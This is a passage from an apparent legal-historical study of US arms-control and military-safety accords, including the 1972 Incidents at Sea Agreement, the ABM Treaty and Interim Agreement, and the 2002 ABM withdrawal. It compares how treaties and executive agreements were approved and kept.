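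The two accords offer little evidence that treaties last longer than executive agreements. The two superpowers' leaders still have a direct link after more than six decades, and neither country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since the test ban entered into force. The treaty has no expiry date and lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but none of the original three parties has left. Both accords were easy to keep, because the hotline was cheap and the test ban let the weapons laboratories keep testing underground.

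The earlier halt to testing separates form from content better, though still imperfectly, because it restricted tests without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 through parallel public statements, a kind of political commitment. The halt needed no Senate vote and took effect within weeks of the start of formal negotiations, but it lasted less than three years. Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume, and the Soviet Union began testing again on September 1, 1961.

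The earlier halt collapsed quickly. The 1963 ban may have lasted longer because it was a treaty, or because it left each side free to do most of the testing it wanted. The earlier halt had covered underground tests, which made it a greater burden on the laboratories and harder to verify. It also coincided with the Berlin crisis of 1961, whereas the treaty began as relations were improving.

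## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, nine years after the hotline agreement. Both are executive agreements, but the hotline requires little of its operators, while the 1972 agreement sets rules for captains and pilots who meet the other side's forces far from home. Because it works only if thousands of officers follow those rules year after year, it is a harder test of what a president can sustain without the Senate.

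### Collisions and the rules against them

In the mid-1960s the Soviet navy began sending ships far from its own coasts to follow American fleets. Soviet crews aimed weapons at American ships, fired flares, shone searchlights at them and got in the way of aircraft carriers launching planes. On May 10 and 11, 1967, the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with two Soviet destroyers in the Sea of Japan. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, proposed that the government consider letting the Navy fire when Soviet ships challenged it like this. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed near the carrier USS *Essex* after several close passes, killing the bomber's crew. American forces also took part in the harassment. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy from 1970, called the encounters a "running game of chicken", and his Soviet counterpart, Sergei Gorshkov, complained of American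 jets buzzing Soviet ships. The historian David Winkler recounts these episodes in a talk published in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996).

The agreement applies on and over the high seas. Its terms (described in Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*) require captains to follow the international rules for preventing collisions, signal their intentions, and stay clear of the other navy's formations and of ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship may shadow another but must not endanger it. The rules set no minimum distances. Neither side may simulate attacks, launch objects toward passing ships, shine lights at their bridges, or perform aerobatics over them. Each government must also warn of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, normally three to five days ahead.

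### Four years of waiting and eighteen days of talks

The official American account, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, dates the US proposal for talks to March 1968. Winkler, relying on a State Department record, dates it to April 16. The Soviet government accepted on November 10, 1970. Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Gorshkov signed the agreement on May 25, 1972, during President Nixon's Moscow summit with Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, and it entered into force the same day.

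The process took 1,500 days from April 16, 1968, and the United States spent 938 of them waiting for a Soviet answer. The talks took only two nine-day sessions, which Smith credits in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* to the naval staffs' practical approach and the lack of publicity. A 66-day wait to enter into force, like the test ban's, would have added about 4 percent to the total. The choice of legal form could not have saved much time, because nearly all the delay came before there was anything to sign.

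Winkler suggests that Moscow may have finally replied as a friendly gesture, after a plane carrying an American general strayed into Soviet Armenia in October 1970 and the Soviet government held the passengers for almost three weeks. He thinks this explains the timing of the reply better than the decision to negotiate. He traces that decision to the navy's worries about its new missile ships, whose captains were often inexperienced and in their early thirties, and about a growing merchant fleet that Western navies could harass. The Soviet navy would also gain prestige as the only Soviet service with a direct relationship to its American counterpart. None of these motives depended on how the United States would approve the agreement.

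American officials reviewed the proposed agreement themselves between the two rounds of talks. At the end of the first round, the heads of the delegations signed a provisional text that covered all the major American aims. Warner warned the White House that the Soviets would want more on encounters between aircraft, which his instructions did not let him discuss. In a White House memorandum, *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, Sonnenfeldt (1971) supported a further study to ensure that the American position would protect military operations and intelligence gathering. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, assigned the study to the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Each could object or ask for changes, as senators could have with a treaty, but in secret and before the text was final.

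Nixon then announced that he would go to Moscow for a summit, which gave the negotiators a deadline. The announcement convinced Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, that there would be a deal, because leaders want agreements to sign at summits. Winkler, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023, presents the story as a lesson for anyone hoping to negotiate similar rules with China.

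### Why the Senate did not vote

Congress might have claimed a say in the agreement because it restricts what American warships and aircraft may do. But the 1961 statute on arms limits did not clearly cover rules of conduct, and the official account says the agreement does not directly affect the size, weaponry or structure of either force. As commander in chief, Nixon could have ordered American captains to follow these rules without an agreement, but the agreement gave him a Soviet promise to follow them too.

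Many of the rules also repeated law the Senate had already approved. The agreement held both navies to the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas, which the United States had ratified as a treaty (Moss, U.S. Naval Institute, 2018).

The Soviet delegation had wanted to set a fixed distance that ships and aircraft would keep from each other. The Americans refused, partly because the US Navy relied more on approaching ships at sea to gather intelligence, since the Soviet navy opened its ships to visitors in foreign ports far less often than the Americans did. They also feared setting a precedent for the ongoing negotiations on the law of the sea. The two sides put the question off. The negotiators kept the naval rules general to suit the Navy and the intelligence agencies, whereas Kennedy had settled for a narrower test ban in 1963 partly because of the Senate.

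The Navy therefore got an agreement that its own officers had helped write and would administer. According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), the agreement succeeded partly because naval officers managed it instead of career diplomats.

Congress's reaction is less well documented. Ford's 1967 proposal shows that members cared about the collisions, but by May 1972 most of the attention went to the ABM Treaty and the limits on offensive missiles, which Nixon signed at the same summit. Congress did not pass the Case Act until that August, so that act did not yet require the administration to send Congress the text of the agreement. There is no sign of organized opposition, but without hearings or a vote there was little occasion to record any. The agreement later had an influential supporter in Warner, who served five terms in the Senate and chaired its Armed Services Committee.

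### How the two navies made it work

The agreement had an initial term of three years and renews automatically for further three-year terms unless either government gives six months' notice of withdrawal. Renewal requires no vote or signature, and either government can withdraw without much of a reason. The agreement has lasted because of the way the navies handled complaints.

When an American crew believed that a Soviet ship or plane had broken the rules, the Navy documented the case and could raise it with the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. The Soviets could do the same through the American attaché in Moscow. Unresolved cases went to an annual meeting that alternated between the countries. The Navy stamped its papers for these meetings "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", and both sides kept the discussions out of the press. Privacy made it easier to admit fault. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat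 who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, heard a Soviet admiral concede that one of his country's pilots had violated the agreement and promise to punish the pilot.

The reviews also changed how the navies operated. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, quotes John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, who told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Both navies had reasons to comply besides legal obligation, since neither wanted to lose a ship to one officer's recklessness and each could answer harassment in kind.

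The two governments could also add to the rules quickly. At its first meeting, a consultative committee under the agreement noticed that merchant ships and other nonmilitary vessels needed more protection. On May 22, 1973, less than a year after the agreement was signed, the governments signed a protocol in which each promised not to simulate attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships. That same year, the navies worked out special signals for captains to tell each other what they were about to do. If the agreement had been a treaty, a president might have had to take the protocol to the Senate because it created a new obligation. The signals would probably have counted as technical detail.

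### Evidence on the number of incidents

Pedrozo writes that incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40 two years after the agreement entered into force. He takes the figures from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired admiral, and does not define an incident. The figures could include near misses or only collisions, and they could rest on American reports alone. According to an account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Lehman said in 1985 that incidents had become much rarer after the agreement, but he was in charge of the US Navy and so was not a neutral source. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) also credits the agreement with making confrontations fewer and less severe. It is therefore fairly well established that incidents declined, but not by how much.

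How much the agreement contributed to the decline is harder to establish. Redden and Saunders attribute the agreement itself to fear of escalation, the increasing similarity of the two navies' surveillance operations, and the easing of tension known as détente. Any of these could have reduced harassment without written rules. But the improvement outlasted détente, since Lehman was speaking when relations were much more tense. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. Both cases suggest, but do not prove, that the rules themselves had some effect.

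The best-known collision of the 1980s happened in waters the agreement did not cover. On February 12, 1988, two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships *Caron* and *Yorktown* off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. The two governments disagreed about whether foreign warships needed permission to pass through such waters, and they settled the dispute in a joint statement in September 1989.

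### Meetings in bad periods

The annual review meeting was the part of the agreement most exposed to politics. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations against the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May, and civilian officials at the Pentagon had already considered delaying or moving it. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against postponement. He warned that the Soviets might claim the United States had breached the agreement and insist on renegotiating it, and he said the review was the proper place to complain about the *Harlan County*. The American delegation went to Moscow on schedule but declined the usual sightseeing trips and banquets.

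Cifrino's first argument depended on the agreement being legally binding, not on a Senate vote, so it would have been the same for a treaty. It would have been weaker if the agreement had been a political commitment.

The reviews continued through the early 1980s, when most other military contact had stopped. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Soviet ships interfered with the American search for wreckage, then stopped when the US Navy warned them about their obligations. An American admiral who attended many of the reviews recalled that the Soviet navy discussed its conduct openly at the May 1984 review. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed the 1985 review from May to November because a Soviet sentry had killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany.

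Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 caused a longer gap between meetings. The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes* (2015) reported that the navies met in June 2015 for the first time since November 2013. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) and the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) and *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) give the dates of later meetings.

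| Year | Meeting under the agreement |
|---|---|
| 2013 | November |
| 2014 | None |
| 2015 | June 10, Naples |
| 2016 | June 8, Moscow |
| 2017 | July 25, Newport, Rhode Island |
| 2018 | July 25, Moscow |
| 2019 | July 18, Washington |
| 2020 | None, because of the pandemic |
| 2021 | May 25, Moscow |
| 2022 onward | None on public record |

The meetings after 2014 were valuable partly because so little other contact remained. *Navy chief* (Copp 2016) reported that Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, wished he could have more such talks with his Russian counterpart. But the meetings did not restore the earlier standard of conduct. In April 2016 Russian attack jets flew within an estimated 30 feet of the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. The Americans raised such flights at the June meeting. The following February a Russian jet passed within 200 yards of the destroyer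 *Porter* in the Black Sea, and in November 2017 a fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. A critic on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog called the meetings "clearly inadequate" because the delegates had little influence over Russian military policy. That is plausible. In Lehman's account, the Soviet navy valued the relationship enough to correct its own crews. But if the later passes were a deliberate show of displeasure with NATO, a complaint from the US Navy would only have confirmed that the Americans had understood it.

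The agreement still appears to be in force. Winkler wrote in December 2023 that it remained in place with Russia, and neither government is known to have given notice since. On its three-year cycle, the latest term began on May 25, 2026. Russia also continues to promote such agreements. Kartashov (2026), in *Denmark Rejects Russia's Proposal on Preventing Incidents at Sea*, reported in October that the Russian embassy in Copenhagen had criticized Denmark for refusing to discuss one. The previous month, a Russian corvette had fired signal flares toward a Danish military helicopter in the Baltic. The embassy said such agreements had long operated between Russia and many NATO countries. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve, including the American one.

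It is less certain whether the agreement's procedures still work, because the naval review meetings that gave the 54-year-old obligation much of its effect may have stopped in 2021. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026) reported in February that the two countries would restore the high-level military contact they had suspended in 2021. That could make it easier to revive the naval reviews, but neither navy appears to have announced one.

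### The idea of making it a treaty

In a 2018 article, Moss suggested several updates to the agreement, including making it a treaty. Russian officials had shown interest in revising it. Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov had named it in 2017 among the agreements the two countries could refresh, and the head of the Russian parliament's defense committee had complained that it set no distances. Moss thought fixed distances might now make sense. Modern sensors let ships and planes observe each other from farther away, and radar and satellite positioning make distances easy to measure. American commanders also have a duty to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, and very little time to decide what a low, fast pass by an attack jet means.

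The two executives could, however, add fixed distances by protocol, without a treaty, as they added the rule on nonmilitary ships in 1973. A treaty would give the rules the Senate's public endorsement and could give them the rank of a federal statute, which might make a later president slower to abandon them. But it would not bind Russia more firmly than the present agreement does, and in practice a president could still withdraw alone.

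The risks of a Senate vote were larger. In 2018, after Russia had seized Crimea and interfered in an American election, 34 senators might well have refused to approve any agreement with Moscow, even one that protected American sailors. Congress had already restricted military cooperation with Russia in a 2014 defense authorization act. Senators who did not want to reject the agreement outright could have attached conditions about Ukraine. A failed vote would have left the 1972 agreement legally intact but shown publicly that it lacked support. A successful vote probably would not have fixed the underlying problem, which was how Russian pilots were flying and perhaps what their orders were.

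### Similar agreements in 1989 and 1998

The Dangerous Military Activities Agreement, which American and Soviet military chiefs signed on June 12, 1989, applied the same approach to all the armed forces. It covers accidental entry into the other side's territory, the use of lasers that could injure people, disruptive actions in areas that both sides have marked for special caution, and interference with command networks. It commits both governments to end any resulting incident quickly and peacefully, without the threat or use of force (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990). It was another executive agreement and could have taken effect at once, but the parties chose January 1, 1990, 203 days after signature. The test ban treaty, which went through Senate hearings, took effect 66 days after it was signed.

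Moss counts the 1989 agreement as a success. There is less evidence for its success than for that of the naval rules, because the 1989 agreement has no comparable public record of meetings and complaints, and the events it covers were always rarer than close encounters at sea.

The agreement with China is a better comparison. On January 19, 1998, the Pentagon and the Chinese defense ministry signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the State Department published in the same official series as the 1972 accord. The agreement set up regular consultations on safety at sea and in the air, but Redden and Saunders find that it is vaguer than its Cold War model and lacks the detailed rules of conduct. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days.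 In March 2009, five Chinese vessels, two of them civilian, obstructed the surveillance ship *Impeccable*.

A lack of rules explains only part of this. In November 2014 the two defense ministries signed a memorandum with rules for encounters between ships, and ten months later they added rules for aircraft. Some of the wording, including a warning against simulated attacks, came from the 1972 agreement. Dangerous encounters continued. In *Improving Risk Reduction and Crisis Management in US-China Relations*, Doshi (2020) considers both the 1998 agreement and the memoranda weaker and less binding than the American–Soviet accords they imitate.

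Winkler partly blames the level at which the ministries signed. Warner and Gorshkov acted for their governments, whereas the Chinese defense ministry committed only itself. China's leaders have repeatedly ordered it to break off contact, usually over Taiwan. He therefore recommends a new executive agreement between the two governments. This might make a suspension more awkward, but leaders who can overrule their defense ministry could also order a pause under a national agreement, as Weinberger did in 1985.

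Redden and Saunders argue more convincingly that China has had a reason not to comply. It objects to American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, where it claims the right to restrict foreign military activity, and harassment makes that surveillance more difficult. The Soviet Union, by contrast, sent its own ships to watch American forces around the world and wanted the same freedom of navigation as the United States. Pedrozo adds that much of the Chinese harassment after 2001 came from fishing boats, cargo ships and civilian patrol vessels, which a copy of the 1972 agreement would not cover. He opposed making one, partly because he expected Beijing to use the negotiations to demand that American forces keep their distance from its coast.

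The consultations with China have nonetheless resumed after their interruptions. Xi Jinping agreed to reopen military channels when he met President Biden in November 2023. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that the two militaries held their annual meeting in November 2026, reviewed how each had followed the rules of behavior, and set topics for 2027. The agreement with China is weaker than the 1972 agreement, but its meetings are now more active, and the leaders of both countries currently want them to take place.

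## The 1972 ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement on missiles

On May 26, 1972, the day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement was signed in Moscow, President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two accords on nuclear missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for such missiles. Nixon submitted the ABM Treaty to the Senate as a treaty. He asked both houses of Congress to approve the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, which made it a congressional-executive agreement. Both accords limited arms and came out of the same negotiations, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), so they allow an unusually close comparison of the two legal forms.

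### What each accord limited

Each government relied on its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and a nationwide missile defense on one side could have taken that ability from the other. The ABM Treaty therefore prohibited nationwide defenses. Secretary of State William Rogers explained in a letter to Nixon that each country could protect two areas, its capital and one field of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) (State Department, 1972). Each area could have at most 100 interceptor missiles and 100 launchers. The treaty also limited radars and banned the development, testing and deployment of defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The United States had to give up a site it had begun building in Montana but could finish one in North Dakota.

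In July 1974 the two governments signed a protocol that reduced each side's allowance to one ABM deployment area. Unlike the 1973 protocol to the naval agreement, it amended a treaty and so needed the Senate's consent. It did not enter into force until 1976.

The Interim Agreement was a five-year freeze to give the governments time to negotiate a fuller treaty on offensive weapons. It banned new fixed launchers for ICBMs and capped launchers on submarines. The United States could keep 1,054 ICBM launchers and 656 submarine launchers, a total of 1,710, according to Koplow's law review article *Constitutional Bait and Switch* (1989). The Soviet Union could keep 1,618 and 740, a total of 2,358. Either side could add submarine launchers, up to a limit, if it retired older launchers. The negotiators counted launchers instead of missiles because satellites could photograph a silo more easily than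 a stored missile.

The freeze left out bombers and the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States led in both. The agreement's text, as reprinted by the National Academies, also allowed both sides to modernize and replace the missiles it covered.

### Why the administration used two routes

In his letter, Rogers gave an official reason for the difference. The Interim Agreement was "limited in scope and time" and meant to last only until a treaty could replace it, whereas the ABM Treaty had unlimited duration. Nixon could not have approved either accord on his own without defying the 1961 statute on arms limits, which required a treaty or an act of Congress.

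Another explanation is that the administration expected senators to resist a treaty that let the Soviet Union keep 648 more launchers than the United States. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Henry Kissinger's office, did predict critics would say that the ABM Treaty left the country with a useless defense of Washington while nothing had been done about Soviet offensive missiles. But a joint resolution offered limited protection against such critics, because the Interim Agreement, by its own terms, could enter into force only if the ABM Treaty did. Just over a third of the senators could therefore have stopped both accords by rejecting the treaty.

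The lower threshold would have mattered only if many senators had supported the limits on defenses but opposed the freeze. Officials could not rule that out in June 1972, and fear of the Senate may have contributed to their choice, but the agreement's short duration is enough to explain that choice.

The freeze was probably easier to accept because it was temporary. The freeze's leading critic, Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, said on August 3 that he was sure the Senate would not want a treaty that set US ceilings far below the Soviet Union's. He was willing to tolerate such ceilings for five years if Congress insisted on better terms afterward.

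### The joint resolution took longer than the treaty

| Step | ABM Treaty | Interim Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | May 26, 1972 | May 26, 1972 |
| House | No vote | August 18, 330–7; amended version September 25, 308–4 |
| Senate | August 3, 88–2 | September 14, with two votes against |
| President's approval | September 30 | September 30 |
| Entry into force | October 3 | October 3 |
| Signature to entry into force | 130 days | 130 days |

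The Senate consented to the ABM Treaty 69 days after the signing. Congress took 122 days to finish the joint resolution on the Interim Agreement, because the two houses passed different versions and the House had to vote again. Nixon ratified the treaty on the day he signed the resolution, so part of the treaty's delay came from the Interim Agreement, which did not need a two-thirds vote. The treaty entered into force 130 days after the signing, almost twice as long as the 1963 test ban took.

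The wait had little practical effect. Rogers reported an understanding, in effect a political commitment, that neither government should do anything in the meantime that either accord would prohibit, unless one of them announced that it would not go ahead.

The joint resolution also gave the House a say that it does not have on treaties. In the House debate, Representative John Ashbrook quoted a committee report stating that members needed to understand both accords to judge either. The House could therefore debate both, though it could vote only on the Interim Agreement.

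### Senator Jackson's amendment

Jackson favored missile defenses and distrusted the easing of relations with Moscow. He had little hope of defeating the accords, so he used the joint resolution to influence the next negotiation. His amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" those allowed the Soviet Union. The analyst Michael Krepon explains in *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that this was clever because few senators wanted to vote against equality and because, once the amendment passed, Jackson could judge whether later presidents had achieved it.

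The House had already passed the resolution without the amendment, 330–7 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*), and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had approved the accords without reservations. But the full Senate adopted Jackson's amendment 56–35 (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). That was five votes short of two-thirds of those voting, but an amendment to a bill needs only a simple majority. The House then accepted the Senate's version.

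Accounts of the White House's role differed. A *Baltimore Sun* editorial that Majority Leader Mike Mansfield placed in the Congressional Record (1972) said the administration backed Jackson after he dropped a threat to abandon the agreement if the Soviet Union pursued a large buildup. When the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained to Kissinger in early August, Kissinger replied that the administration was neutral, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Dobrynin doubted this because the Senate's Republican leader, Hugh Scott, had put his name to the measure, and he asked how Americans would feel if Moscow attached its own reservations.

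The amendment did not change the agreement, so it required no Soviet consent. It also did not bind the president, since it only "urges and requests". Other members used the resolution for their own purposes. The enacted law (U.S. Congress, 1972) opens by endorsing parts of a separate declaration of principles that Nixon and Brezhnev signed on May 29, including its reference to equality.

Jackson's amendment influenced later talks. In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok that the next accord should set an equal ceiling on each side's strategic weapons. In a speech published by the Ford Library, Ford called this a decisive step. Equality was an obvious goal for American negotiators anyway, so the amendment does not fully explain the equal ceiling. But it made a lower ceiling for the United States hard to defend in Congress.

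It also left Jackson free to decide what equality meant. In the 1972 debate he spoke at different times of equal numbers of launchers, of numbers adjusted for throw-weight (the payload a missile can carry), and of a balance that included bombers. The SALT II treaty, which President Carter signed in 1979, set equal overall ceilings, but Jackson still judged that it did not meet his standard.

The military attached conditions to its support, as it had in 1963. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1972, says in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) that the imbalance worried him deeply and that he supported the accords because Nixon had firmly committed to modernizing American strategic forces. The Chiefs obtained promises much like the test ban safeguards, although one of the two accords needed only simple majorities.

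Using a congressional-executive agreement lowered the threshold for approval but still let opponents seek changes. Senators can attach conditions to a treaty by simple majority too, but a joint resolution can also be amended in the House, and the two chambers must settle any differences between their versions before it becomes law.

### Heavy missiles and the limits of a unilateral statement

The Interim Agreement prohibited new launchers for "heavy" ICBMs, a class that worried American planners because the Soviet SS-9 could carry a very large payload. The negotiators could not agree on what counted as heavy, so the American delegation issued a unilateral statement that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one as heavy. The Soviet delegation rejected this definition to protect new missiles that the Americans knew were already in development.

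Nixon's officials attached the statement to the agreement when they sent it to Congress. Koplow recounts that they never quite told members the Soviets had accepted the definition, but Kissinger called the statement a "safeguard", and many senators believed there was an understanding. The Soviet Union soon began testing and deploying the SS-19, which was heavier than its older light missiles but lighter than the SS-9. Some members of Congress complained that the administration had misled them.

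American officials raised the SS-19 in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the ABM Treaty had created to handle compliance questions, but eventually conceded that the missile did not violate the Interim Agreement. An administration's statements to Congress can limit how the United States interprets its own promises, but they do not bind another government that has refused to agree to them. A treaty would have had the same weakness. SALT II addressed it with a definition that both sides accepted.

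### Observance after 1977

The Interim Agreement expired on October 3, 1977, before SALT II was finished. In September the two governments had issued separate statements that they would keep to the agreement's limits while the talks continued. These political commitments avoided a new fight in Congress over extending the unequal ceilings that Jackson had attacked.

The freeze was legally binding for five years, and successive presidents continued to respect it as policy for more than eight years afterward. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the SALT accords, followed a policy of not undercutting them until May 1986, when he announced that the United States would no longer base its decisions about strategic forces on their limits.

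Legal form still mattered to compliance, because the 1977 statements could rely on defined limits and a working commission that came from binding agreements. The two governments also had a practical reason to continue, since each could add launchers quickly if the other did. But their reciprocal restraint did not depend on a Senate vote or on a legal obligation still in force.

### The dispute over reinterpretation

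The ABM Treaty attracted little controversy for a decade. On March 23, 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program meant to make ballistic missiles obsolete. The Pentagon planned to spend $70 billion on it by 1993. Some of the proposed defenses used lasers or particle beams in space, where the treaty banned development, testing, and deployment. In October 1985 the administration adopted a new interpretation of the treaty that would allow more of this work.

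The dispute was about how the treaty dealt with technology that did not exist in 1972. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight and noted that such systems "currently" consisted of interceptors, launchers and radars. The parties promised, in an agreed statement attached to the treaty, to discuss limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles". Under the original interpretation, Article II covered anything that did the job of an ABM system, so the ban on space-based systems applied to lasers too. Under the new interpretation, Article II covered only the kinds of equipment it listed. Lasers would then fall under the agreed statement alone, so the United States could develop and test them in space and would need Soviet agreement only to deploy them.

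Because Nixon had sought the Senate's consent, opponents could compare the new interpretation with what his officials had said at the time. Rogers's letter described Article II as defining an ABM system by its function, which favors the original interpretation. The letter's passage on future systems mentioned only deployment, which gave the new interpretation some support. But most of the senior American negotiators rejected the new interpretation. The exception was Paul Nitze, the only one then serving under Reagan. Nixon later said that his administration had presented the original interpretation to the Senate.

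The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, replied that the text, the negotiating record and the Senate's proceedings were all ambiguous. He also told a joint hearing of two Senate committees in March 1987 that the Senate consents to the treaty as made, "irrespective of the explanations" senators receive. Joseph Biden, who was presiding, called this "absolutely staggering".

Sofaer later said he had meant only that such explanations do not bind the other country. But in May the administration set out a broader rule, which critics named the Sofaer Doctrine. Under this rule, a president was bound by what officials had told the Senate about a treaty only if the Senate had generally understood the point, the executive had clearly intended the Senate to understand it, and the Senate had relied on it.

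The reasonable worry behind this position is that the Senate's record could have held the United States to a stricter treaty than the Soviet Union, which would have been free to test lasers in space when the United States was not. The worry was weak in this case because Moscow publicly held to the original interpretation.

Senators objected that the doctrine would make treaties unworkable. Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, warned that the Senate would have to write every important explanation into its resolution of consent and study the whole secret negotiating record. Neither Nunn nor Biden had been in the Senate when it approved the ABM Treaty. Their defense of the Senate's share of the treaty power gave the treaty influential supporters long after most of the senators who voted for it had left.

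Congress used the budget to enforce the original interpretation of the treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee approved a resolution by Biden that would have held presidents to the explanations their officials gave the Senate, but it never reached the floor. Instead, both houses passed ordinary legislation, the defense authorization act for 1988 and 1989, which denied money for any SDI tests beyond a published list. All the listed tests were consistent with the original interpretation. The record of the 1972 proceedings gave senators a strong argument, but that argument would not have stopped a test without Congress's power to withhold funds.

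It is uncertain how much the treaty constrained SDI. The Reagan administration had said since 1985 that it would observe the original interpretation as a matter of policy, though it denied any legal duty to do so. SDI's director testified that work could continue under that interpretation into the early 1990s, while Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, thought the treaty might already be slowing the program. If the director was right, compliance barely limited the program while Reagan was in office. The Clinton administration formally returned to the original interpretation in 1993.

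The fight carried over to the next arms treaty, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of ground-based missiles. When Reagan sought the Senate's consent, it voted 72 to 27 to add a condition. The condition required the United States to interpret the treaty according to the common understanding of the president and the Senate, based partly on what officials had told the Senate, unless the Senate or Congress approved a change. The Senate then consented to the treaty by 93 to 5. Reagan ratified it and afterward wrote that the condition could not reduce his constitutional powers. Senator Robert Byrd answered that Reagan had accepted the condition by ratifying the treaty. Koplow called the result an impasse.

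The Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty by building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The treaty required new radars of this kind to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. American officials complained for years, and the treaty was still in force when the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

### Withdrawal in 2002

A general who had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty told senators in 1987 that if the United States wanted to abandon the treaty's limits, it should do so openly, without the pretense of a new interpretation. President George W. Bush later did so openly by withdrawing under Article XV, which allowed a party to leave on six months' notice "if it decides" that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The party had to explain the events but did not need anyone else to accept the explanation.

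Bush gave notice of withdrawal on December 13, 2001, to Russia and three other former Soviet republics, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In the diplomatic notes, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002), the United States argued that other states and groups were acquiring weapons of mass destruction, that some had shown they were ready to use them against the United States, and that it therefore needed defenses the treaty prohibited. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002, after the treaty had been in force for more than 29 years.

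Bush did not ask either house for approval, and neither house demanded it. In early June Senator Russ Feingold tried and failed to open a debate, according to The Nation's *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight*. On June 6 Representative Dennis Kucinich offered a resolution calling on Bush to seek Congress's approval. The Speaker ruled that the House could not take it up at that time, and members voted 254 to 169 to set aside Kucinich's appeal.

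Five days later Kucinich and 31 other representatives sued. They argued that the Constitution makes treaties, like statutes, part of the supreme law of the land, so a president cannot end either alone. The administration replied that the president's power over foreign relations included withdrawing from treaties and that the courts should not hear the case.

On December 30, 2002, Judge John Bates dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush* on two grounds without deciding the constitutional question. The first was standing, which requires people who sue to have suffered a concrete injury of their own. Bates relied on *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court turned away members of Congress who objected to a law giving the president a line-item veto. Kucinich and his colleagues likewise complained of a loss of power that affected every member of Congress equally. They had also been able to vote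 on the matter in the House, where they lost.

Bates's second ground was that the dispute was a political question. He followed the four justices who had taken that view in *Goldwater v. Carter*, the 1979 case on the Taiwan defense treaty. He thought a ruling was especially inappropriate when Congress itself had not claimed that the president had taken away one of its rights. A suit authorized by the Senate or the House would have had a stronger case for standing, though it might still have failed as a political question. The Arms Control Association reported that the representatives decided in January 2003 not to appeal.

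The Senate's two-thirds vote in 1972 had helped senators stop Reagan from reinterpreting the treaty while claiming to comply with it. It gave them no comparable way to stop Bush, who accepted the original meaning and used the withdrawal clause the Senate had approved with the rest of the treaty. Congress could still have refused to fund the defenses Bush wanted to build, as it had refused to fund tests in 1987, but that would have required majorities in both houses, which opponents of the withdrawal did not have.

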